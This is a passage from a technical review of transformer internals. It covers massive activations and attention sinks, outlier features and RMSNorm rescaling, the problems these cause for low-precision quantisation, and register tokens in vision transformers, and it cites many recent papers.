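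$$y_k \approx \sum_m \lambda_m (\mathbf{s}_m \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$$

In most channels no eigenvalue stands out. In the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so only its term matters. RMSNorm gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$ if the learned gain is counted as part of the weight matrices. If $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the eigenvector $\mathbf{s}$, then $\mathbf{s} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

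$$y_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The preprint prints this last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, without the square.) With 4,096 channels, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a vector in a random direction, so the output is about $\lambda$. A vector at 45 degrees to $\mathbf{s}$ gives an output 2,048 times as large. The same block can therefore have little effect on nearly all tokens and produce an enormous value for one.

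The large eigenvalue comes from unusual weights. In a spike channel, some hidden unit has a very large $w_{kj}$, and its two rows $\mathbf{g}_j$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ point in nearly the same direction. That unit alone contributes an eigenvalue of about $w_{kj}\|\mathbf{g}_j\|\|\mathbf{u}_j\|$. (Such large entries include the super weights, single parameters whose removal wrecks a language model.)

All the spike channels in a block share nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}$, so an input close to that direction activates them all together. For every token, the ratio between two channels' values equals the ratio of their eigenvalues. Each channel's sign is also fixed, because its eigenvalue multiplies a square, which can't be negative. These properties explain most of the regularities that Sun, Chen and colleagues described two years earlier.

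### One input channel, and a gate that is not linear

In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues challenged part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In the block that produces the spike, they compared the first tokens' gate vectors before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 1.

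| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Gating channel | Sign that triggers the spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | Positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | Positive |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | Positive |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | Negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | Negative |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | Negative |

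They judge that only Llama 2 7B, the model used for the original derivation, comes close enough. They propose instead that a single channel of the block's input controls the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. In one sequence of random tokens, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the four later tokens. The first token's other channels were all below 2 in magnitude. When channel 894 is about 8.8, the block's outputs reach about 400.

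Mao and colleagues then tested the block without text, filling its input with random numbers, a few of them very large. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest number into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or channel 1742.

Their explanation also leads to a square. Suppose channel $i$ of the input has the value $x$ and the other channels stay fixed. As $x$ grows, the gate value of hidden unit $j$ approaches $x\,g_{ji}$, where $g_{ji}$ is its weight for that channel. If $g_{ji}$ is positive, SiLU passes this almost unchanged, and if it is negative, SiLU squashes it to nearly zero. The other factor approaches $x\,u_{ji}$, so the output approaches

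$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\, g_{ji} > 0} g_{ji}\, u_{ji}\, \mathbf{w}_j$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$. For channel 894, hidden unit 1417 dominates this sum almost completely. The output is therefore close to a multiple of one column, and that column has a few very large entries in the channels where the massive activations appear. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share this role.

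Most of the first account still holds. An early feed-forward block produces the spike, its output grows with the square of the input, and a few hidden units determine which channels spike and in what proportions. The near-linear assumption was stricter than necessary. The cosine test covers every hidden unit in the block, including the many that SiLU shuts off, but amplification requires an open gate only in the few units that produce the spike. However, the formula's symmetry doesn't hold in a real block. The formula gives the same value, $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$, for an input and its negative, but reversing the input closes the gate, so the gating channel works in only one direction.

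An experiment by Mao and colleagues also complicates the single-channel claim. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token with a range of values and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. The average was 0.89 in the unaltered model and stayed there for every value down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Some of the remaining attention is unavoidable because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. They report massive activations throughout the upper range of values. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to cause a spike, but other channels must be able to cause one without it, unless channel 894 is negative enough to shut the gate.

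RMSNorm's gain also contributes to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) traced those in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. In earlier layers, RMSNorm's output for the first token was similar in size to its output for other tokens. At layer 7, the first token's output was much larger because more of that token's vector lay in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then did most of the amplifying.

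Models can also develop massive activations without this kind of block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was 3,818. When they replaced its feed-forward blocks with single linear layers, which can't multiply two quantities together, the largest activation was still 688. When they used only attention blocks, it was 637. In these models, the values built up over many layers instead of appearing in one.

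### Why the first token spikes

Because the first token can attend only to itself, its attention output is just its own value vector from each head, converted back to $d$ channels and added up:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbf{W}_O \mathbf{W}_V \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1 = \mathbf{W}_{VO}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{VO}$ is the same for every prompt. The output for any later token also depends on which tokens came before it and how much attention each received.

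Training must also have shaped this linear map to send nearly all words close to the direction that triggers the amplifier, since a fixed linear map doesn't by itself send different words in the same direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this by putting every item in a model's vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items became spike tokens, and in all seven models tested the share was above 98%. Most of the items that didn't spike were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had barely moved from their random initial values. The items that spiked in first position rarely did so in later positions.

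Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether isolation causes sinks. They changed the attention mask of Llama 2 7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, while later tokens could still attend to it. That token became a new sink, and the same thing happened in Llama 3 8B. A token therefore becomes a sink because it receives nothing from other tokens, which usually happens when it is first in the sequence.

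Li and colleagues attribute the effect to averaging. A later token's attention output is an average of many value vectors, whose differences partly cancel. If a head spreads its weight evenly over ten unrelated tokens, the average strays from the typical value vector only about a third as far as a single token would. The first token's output keeps its full deviation. To test this, they took the attention output $\mathbf{o}$ of an ordinary token and exaggerated its distance from the mean output $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

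$$\mathbf{o}' = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \lambda(\mathbf{o} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\lambda$ is a factor set by hand, not an eigenvalue. Raising it turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. So making the vector longer isn't enough to create a sink, and its direction has to differ from the average.

In Llama 2 7B, the unaveraged vector then activates hidden unit 7890 in layer 2, which writes mainly to a few channels, including 2533. Mao and colleagues independently identified unit 7890 as one of two units that cause the model's spike. The averaging account also fits Gu and colleagues' finding that text made of one repeated token has no single sink, because averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged.

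Delimiters such as full stops and line breaks reach a similar state in a different way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the starting vectors of these tokens line up with RMSNorm's gain, so they are unusually large after normalisation. In many early-layer heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, which leaves it almost as isolated as the first token.

### From spike to sink

RMSNorm rescales the hidden state before attention, so attention never receives the huge value itself. If one of 4,096 channels is at 1,000 and the rest are at 1, the root-mean-square is about 15.7, so the outlier becomes about 64 and every other channel about 0.06, ignoring the gain. No channel can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so raising the outlier to 10,000 leaves it at about 64 and reduces the others to about 0.006. This may explain why the sink ratio didn't rise when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained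 a model without weight decay. The model's largest activation tripled to 12,275, but its sink ratio was 34%, compared with 46% in the standard model.

The outlier also makes the vectors of different tokens point in nearly the same direction. Suppose two tokens have 1,000 in the same channel, while each of the other 4,095 channels is 1 or −1 at random. Their cosine similarity is about 1,000,000/1,004,095, or 0.996, whereas without the shared outlier the vectors would be almost perpendicular. RMSNorm then gives them the same length, so attention receives nearly the same vector from both. Real spike tokens have two or more massive activations, but the ratio between these activations is nearly the same from token to token, so the vectors still point in nearly the same direction.

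Measurements agree with this. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between different spike tokens approaches 1 after the early block. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector stays nearly constant across inputs in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so a fixed start token can't be the reason. Li and colleagues measured the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B after RMSNorm, with the gain applied. Channel 2533 was 1.26 and the other channels averaged 0.0048 in magnitude, a ratio of 263. The gain evidently shrinks the outlier greatly, but the outlier still dominates the vector.

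Each head computes its keys from this vector. If $C$ is the set of spike channels, the key of a spike token is

$$\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{W}_K \tilde{\mathbf{h}} \approx \sum_{c \in C} \tilde{h}_c\, \mathbf{W}_K \mathbf{e}_c$$

where $\mathbf{W}_K \mathbf{e}_c$ is the column of the key matrix that reads channel $c$. The key is a mixture of a few fixed columns in nearly fixed proportions, so it hardly depends on the text. This gives each head a constant key that its queries can learn to match. In a head with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In a head without one, they don't.

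Sun, Chen and colleagues had already seen attention concentrate on spike tokens in Llama 2 7B. The concentration begins in layer 3, directly after the massive activations appear, and falls on both the first token and the first full stop. The attention logits between ordinary tokens are then mostly negative, while those with spike tokens are slightly positive, so the softmax gives the spike tokens a large share of the attention.

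Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by deleting only what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the BOS token. The BOS token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the share of heads with a sink fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. The sinks in this trained model therefore depend on the massive activation. In some other models they found sinks that survived such a deletion, and a model trained with a different kind of normalisation can have sinks with hardly any massive activations. Findings on GPT-OSS conflict. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and sinks on the BOS token of the 20B version, whereas *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found neither on real tokens.

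### Bias terms, limits on mixing, and compression

A constant vector can do more than attract attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output of each token $i$ into the part that comes from the spike tokens, $C'$, and the part that comes from all others:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \in C'} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j + \sum_{j \notin C'} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

In Llama 2 7B, the first sum was nearly identical for every token in a sentence and very similar across sentences. It acts like the bias $\mathbf{b}$ in a linear layer $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input. Acting as a bias is the best-supported of the proposed functions, and it explains why the model keeps working when the massive activations are set to their average values but collapses when they are set to zero.

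*Contribution Weights* (2026) suggests how the bias account could be reconciled with the no-op account, in which the sink contributes almost nothing. The value vectors of sink tokens are small, but they point against those of ordinary tokens. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink and spreads the other 10% over ordinary tokens, a sink value one ninth as long as the ordinary tokens' average value, and pointing the opposite way, would cancel their contribution exactly. When the researchers shrank the sink's value vectors, perplexity rose steadily, so the trained model does use them. But the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with a sink value fixed at zero performed about as well as ordinary ones, so a model trained that way can do without this bias.

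*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account of sinks by giving massive activations a separate role. In this account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. The RMSNorm example suggests how. Once the first token's other channels have shrunk to 0.06, tokens that attend to it receive a constant and almost no information about the word itself. The paper also reports that when massive activations were suppressed entirely, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. That makes sense if massive activations mainly serve to make the first token harmless to attend to, since a token without a value vector is already harmless.

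Shi and colleagues argue that the constancy of the first-token vector also makes attention less responsive to the text. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they masked the 10% of the vector's channels with the largest gains before it entered attention, without training the model further. Scores rose on all five benchmarks, but by less than one point each.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues make the broadest claim, that massive activations compress the model's representations. They stack the vectors of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and their entropy measures how evenly the rows use those directions:

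$$H(\mathbf{X}) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}$$

Earlier research had found that this entropy drops in the middle layers, a pattern known as the compression valley. Their theorem shows that one very long row is enough to cause it. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $\mathbf{x}_0$, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_0$. Then

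$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \sum_{i \neq 0} \|\mathbf{x}_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i \;\ge\; M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\|\mathbf{X}\mathbf{v}\|^2$ over all vectors $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1. Choosing $\mathbf{v}$ along $\mathbf{x}_0$ gives the middle expression. For example, if the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, then $p_1$ is at least 0.99 and the entropy is at most about 0.14 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length.

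In real models, the two changes coincide. Across six models, the layer-to-layer change in the length of the BOS token's vector correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy. In Llama 3 8B, the deletion that removed the sinks also kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, instead of the usual 0.02. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to build a theory of three phases: early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while sinks limit mixing, and the last layers refine it into a prediction.

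The theorem is correct, but it implies very little about the other tokens. In the example, the 99 ordinary vectors could be as varied as possible, all perpendicular to one another, and the entropy would still be close to zero. RMSNorm also rescales each token separately, so no block receives a matrix in which one row is a hundred times as long as the rest. Showing that the model compresses information about the text would require measuring the entropy without the spike tokens.

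Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that vectors from the middle layers work best for tasks such as classification and retrieval, scoring 10% to 20% higher than those from early or late layers, but next-word prediction improves all the way to the last layer. The comparisons are between layers of the same model, not between models with and without massive activations, so anything else that changes with depth could explain these results.

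## Outlier features and how they rescale everything else

A massive activation shrinks the rest of the vector for a few tokens, such as the first one. An outlier feature is large on nearly every token, so any effect it has on the rest of the vector also applies to ordinary words. There was no good account of what outlier features are for until 2026.

### From BERT to larger models

Kovaleva and colleagues found BERT's outliers by looking at its parameters. BERT's normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In channels 308 and 381 of the 110-million-parameter version, both numbers were far from the average in at least half of the layers. Zeroing these 48 parameters (two per channel in each of 12 layers) raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it to 2.31. Zeroing the 24 largest biases in the model and their scaling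 factors raised it to only 3.42. The damage therefore depends on the outliers sharing a channel across layers, as well as on their size.

The channel numbers have no meaning. Two published versions of BERT with the same architecture have outliers in different channels, with different signs.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that tokens that occurred more often in the training data tended to have larger values in the outlier channels. For channel 381, this correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also did the most damage. With both channels disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom. Two transformers, one trained on protein sequences and the other on audio, had no outliers, perhaps because their vocabularies contain only 30 to 40 tokens.

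However, word frequency can't be the only cause. Puccetti and colleagues also found two outlier channels in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary. Disabling them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image classification task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Disabling BERT's outliers also removed the vertical stripes from its attention maps. These stripes appear where many tokens attend to the same separator or punctuation mark, which serves as an attention sink. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found that over 97% of the values more than six standard deviations from the mean in the output of two late feed-forward blocks occurred at separators, full stops and commas. BERT therefore seems to have both channels that are fairly large on almost all tokens and extreme values on a few tokens that serve as sinks.

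When Dettmers and colleagues set all the outlier channels in larger models to zero, at most seven per model, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000% and the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. Zeroing seven random channels raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

### The supposed jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues also reported that outlier features spread suddenly as models grow. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with them rose from 35% to 75%. Simple 8-bit storage began to fail at about the same size.

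Later work has not supported a threshold in model size, and the original data already gave reason to doubt one. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same models by perplexity instead of parameter count, the spread of outliers was smooth. The number of outlier channels also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but it did not rise steadily with model size.

The cutoff of 6.0 in their definition also matters, because a channel that grows gradually seems to appear suddenly when it crosses a fixed threshold. Instead, He and colleagues used a relative measure, the kurtosis of the channels' typical sizes. It is 1 if all channels are equally large and equals the number of channels if one dominates completely. By this measure, models with only 130 million parameters developed outlier features under every standard kind of normalisation they tried.

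Large models can also work without outlier features. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 52 billion parameters whose average score on eight tasks changed by less than 0.3% when they converted its weights and activations to 8 bits. The score of OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size, fell by about 42% on a comparable set of tasks. To find the reason, Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with 6 billion parameters and varied one setting at a time. Conversion lowered the score by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001. Scores fell more for models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, than for models trained in bf16, which has a wider one. This may be why BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained in bf16, was easier to convert than OPT. The cutoff of 6.0 was too high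 to pick out outlier channels in any of these models, including those that converted badly.

At 7 billion parameters, He and colleagues compared two designs. The standard one reached an average kurtosis of over 600 within 6 billion training tokens, while one without the usual normalisation layers stayed below 10 and had about the same loss. The jump at 6.7 billion parameters was probably real for the models that Dettmers and colleagues measured, but it came from how those models were trained and where the cutoff lay.

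### A control over the size of each layer's input

RMSNorm discards the overall size of a vector. If every channel doubles, the root-mean-square doubles too, so the next block receives the same input. A block can therefore receive a weaker input for one token than for another only if something in the vector counts towards the root-mean-square without reaching the block.

Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier features rescale the other channels, as massive activations do. A large channel raises the root-mean-square that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks all the others. RMSNorm then multiplies each channel by its learned gain. The gain for the outlier channel is tiny, for example 0.006 where a typical gain is 1, so it removes most of the outlier after the other channels have been shrunk.

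Their proof makes this exact. Let $r = |h_c| / \|\mathbf{h}\|$ be the outlier channel's share of the vector's length, $g_{\max}$ the largest gain, and $\varepsilon$ the outlier channel's gain divided by $g_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})\big) \;\le\; g_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

With an ordinary gain, $\varepsilon$ is 1, the right-hand side is $g_{\max}$, and the outlier has no effect on the limit. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the limit falls towards zero as $r$ approaches 1, so the model can shrink a block's input by raising one number.

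Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels. One is an outlier with a gain of 0.006, and the others all have a value of 1 and a gain of 1. If the outlier's value is 64, the ordinary channels reach the block at 0.71 and the outlier at 0.27. If the outlier rises to 200, the ordinary channels drop to 0.30, but the outlier reaches the block at only 0.37. Without the small gain, it would have reached the block at 61 and dominated the other channels.

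A model could also scale down a block's input by lowering all the gains together, provided the scale should be the same for every token. Outlier features do vary little with the text, but even a large constant outlier has an effect that gains can't reproduce, because it lets some of the vector's size survive normalisation. With the outlier at 200, doubling the ordinary channels raises their values at the block from 0.30 to 0.54, whereas with no outlier, doubling them changes nothing.

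If the outlier varies between tokens, the model can also weaken some tokens more than others. The BERT results suggest one use for this, because larger outliers on common words would weaken those words. Neither Puccetti and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues test this.

The best evidence for this account is that a large activation and a small gain occur together in the same channel. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was the outlier, and its gain was far from 1 in every layer, with a minimum of 0.004. Attention sinks similarly combine a large logit with a small value vector, which is why Qiu and colleagues chose the name "residual sink".

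They also trained a two-billion-parameter model in which they replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 73, as the account predicts. The loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22, but training was stable only at about a ninth of the usual learning rate, so some of that increase may be unrelated to outliers.

It is less certain whether this rescaling is essential, the word used in the paper's title. The 7-billion-parameter design from He and colleagues has no standard normalisation layers and very weak outlier features, yet it matches an ordinary model. It also scales down what each block adds to the residual stream and controls the size of the attention logits by other means. Models may therefore need some control over size, but not need outliers to provide it. Qiu and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments with explicit gates,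 and they leave open why rescaling helps training.

The mechanism doesn't require a small gain either. Of the normalisation methods He and colleagues compared, the one with no learned gains produced the highest kurtosis. The next block's weight matrices could mute the channel instead, since multiplying a channel by 0.006 is equivalent to multiplying the weights applied to it by 0.006.

The last layer seems to be different. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the final vectors of eight models, which the models use to compute next-token scores. In Pythia 12B, an open model, 36 of the 5,120 channels were extreme on at least half of the inputs. Setting them to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different words the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 channels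 kept, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts.

These channels contribute directly to the output. For the common words they make more likely, the 36 channels add about as much to the score as the other 5,084 combined. Large gains in the final normalisation appear to boost them, whereas the gains in Qiu and colleagues' models mute the outliers. Most of the 36 are not outliers in earlier layers. Removing outliers also had the opposite effect in BERT, which then predicted common words more often. The effect isn't universal, since OPT 13B and Gemma 9B lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Outlier channels in the last layer are probably a separate structure that meets the same definition.

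### Outlier features without massive activations

If outlier features serve RMSNorm and massive activations serve attention sinks, a model that can switch off its attention heads another way should lose the massive activations but keep the outlier features. Qiu and colleagues compared four recent models on the same texts.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier features |
|---|---|---|---|
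| Qwen3-235B | Strong, on the first token | Over 1,000 on the first token, in channels 1423 and 1806 | Yes, in channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next (gated attention) | Weaker | None; the largest value is 38.5 | Yes, in channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS (learned sink parameters) | None on real tokens | None on real tokens | Yes |

The last two rows match the prediction. Neither a gate nor a learned sink changes how RMSNorm treats the residual stream. The Qwen3-Next result is firmer, because findings on GPT-OSS conflict.

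These four models differ in many other ways, so the two-billion-parameter models that Qiu and colleagues trained themselves are a useful check. Replacing ordinary attention with linear attention, which has no softmax, eliminated the massive activations and cut the largest value from 6,000 to 510, but outlier features remained. With gated attention, the largest value was still 2,800, mainly because of outlier features. So an outlier feature in one model can be as large as a massive activation in another.

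### Why one large channel ruins low precision

Engineers store and multiply numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, a technique called quantisation. The simplest 8-bit method finds the largest magnitude $m$ in a set of numbers, divides the range from $-m$ to $m$ into equal steps, and rounds each number to the nearest step:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{m}{127}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x}{m}\right)$$

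If the largest value is 60, the step is 60/127, or about 0.47, and every value between about -0.24 and 0.24 becomes zero. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 round to 0, 0 and 0.94. If the largest value were 3, they would round to 0.094, 0.189 and 0.992. A single large channel therefore erases much of the information in the others. Reducing the outlier to 3 before rounding would preserve the small values but badly distort the outlier, which the model depends on.

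Separate scales for separate groups of numbers help only if the groups suit the outliers. A layer multiplies a matrix of activations $\mathbf{X}$, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights $\mathbf{W}$:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{kj}$$

A scale for each token $i$ or each output $j$ is the same for every term in the sum, so the hardware can apply it once at the end. But an outlier feature is large in nearly every row, so it makes nearly every token's scale too large for the other features. A scale for each channel $k$ would isolate the outlier, but that scale changes from term to term, so it can't be moved outside the sum.

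Dettmers and colleagues measured how 8-bit quantization affects a model with 13 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 in 8 bits with one scale per matrix, and 16.49 in 8 bits with one scale per token. With one scale per matrix, it did worse than a model half its size quantized the same way. Their remedy, LLM.int8(), multiplies any channel containing a value above 6 in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% in 8 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45. This split is hard to run efficiently on hardware, though, and can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

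### How current methods cope

At 8 bits the problem is now mostly under control. SmoothQuant, a method from 2022, divides each outlier channel by a factor and multiplies the weights that read it by the same factor. The sum stays the same, but the range of the activations narrows and the range of the weights widens, which the weights can tolerate. Widely used 8-bit floating-point formats also help, because their steps are finer for small numbers than for large ones. If the largest value is 60, the usual format rounds only values below about 0.0001 to zero. When Qiu and colleagues converted a 24-billion-parameter model to such a format, its scores changed little.

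Four bits can represent far fewer values than eight. Quantizing the same model, which uses gated attention but still has outlier features, to four bits lowered its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 50.9, and SmoothQuant recovered only 0.3 of a point. The four-bit format was NVFP4, which is designed for recent NVIDIA chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes it. Each number is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and each block of 16 numbers shares a scale that maps its largest member to 6. If that member is 60, the scale is 10, and any neighbour below 2.5 becomes zero. That cutoff is about ten times higher than in the 8-bit example, but it affects only the 15 other numbers in the block.

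A common remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding them. A Hadamard matrix $\mathbf{H}$ mixes $n$ channels by adding and subtracting them, then dividing by $\sqrt{n}$. The product doesn't change, because $(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{H})(\mathbf{H}^\top\mathbf{W}) = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{W}$. An outlier of 60 becomes 15 in each of 16 channels, or less than 1 in each of 4,096, but larger matrices take more computation to apply. According to *OffQ* (2026), activations still vary too much for reliable 4-bit storage even after rotation.

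Three methods from 2026 instead exploit the fact that outlier features stay in the same channels:

- OffQ rotates the activations so that the outliers gather in as few channels as possible, and then places one of these channels in each group.
- *OCGQuant* (2026) found persistent outlier channels in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and rearranges which channels share a block, using statistics collected in advance.
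- *OSC* (2026) handles the outlier channels separately and falls back on 8 bits for the input to a feed-forward block's last matrix, where outliers are less concentrated.

Training in 4 bits is harder than converting a finished model because the outliers move during training. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that large values drift between channels during the first few thousand steps and later settle in a few channels. This fits the finding that the two copies of BERT have outliers in different channels. Which channel becomes an outlier seems to depend on chance differences between training runs.

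NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while a model trained in 8 bits scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model's loss was about 1.5% higher by the end of training. The recipe applies 16×16 Hadamard matrices in one of the three matrix multiplications of each training step and keeps about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in higher precision. Training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used this recipe as its baseline a year later.

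Dong and colleagues added a correction for outliers. Their method periodically identifies the channels with persistently large values, and it adds back their rounding error. Together with higher precision for a few sensitive operations, this reduced the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% in a linear-attention model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Instead of working around outliers, as all these methods do, one can train a model that has few of them. Bondarenko and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT whose perplexity rose from 4.49 to an average of 1,294 after simple 8-bit quantisation. In a version whose attention weights could reach exactly zero, it rose only from 4.41 to 4.55. Similarly, a 125-million-parameter language model trained by He and colleagues had a perplexity of 14.71 at full precision and 14.87 in 8 bits. That model combined their design, which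 omits standard normalisation, with a different optimiser.

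## Register tokens in vision models

Designers can give oversized values a place where they do little harm, rather than prevent them. Register tokens do this in vision transformers by holding oversized values that would otherwise appear in the tokens that represent parts of the image.

### From an image to patch tokens

In a vision transformer, an image of $H \times W$ pixels, cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels, gives

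$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens. For an image of 224×224 pixels and patches of 14×14, that is 256 tokens. Each patch has 14×14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into the token's starting vector. The model then adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Many models also have a CLS token, a learned vector that belongs to no patch and whose final value represents the whole image. There is usually no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other.

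Classifiers often use only the CLS token. But segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation use the patch vectors, so they become less accurate if a patch's vector stops describing the patch.

### Background patches that describe the whole image

LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch vectors, worked well on DINO, a vision transformer trained on images alone, but poorly on its stronger successor, DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues traced this to the oversized vectors on background patches, which also appear as bright spots in attention maps. In the largest DINOv2, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They fell on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where overwriting loses little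 information.

To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that predict something from a single token's vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
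| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A single high-norm patch, usually from plain background, was enough to identify the aircraft in 79% of the pictures. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image.

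They therefore gave the models spare tokens for this purpose. A register token starts as a learned vector, the same for every image, and the model discards it at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. Registers removed the high-norm patches and raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and its segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9. With DINOv2, LOST's score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4, still below the 61.9 it reached with the original DINO. LOST's score also rose with DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

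The registers took over the role of the high-norm outlier patches. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on one of these patches identified 73.3% of aircraft. In a model with one register, a probe on the register identified 71.1%. Probes on ordinary patches identified about 15% in both models.

### The neurons that create the outliers

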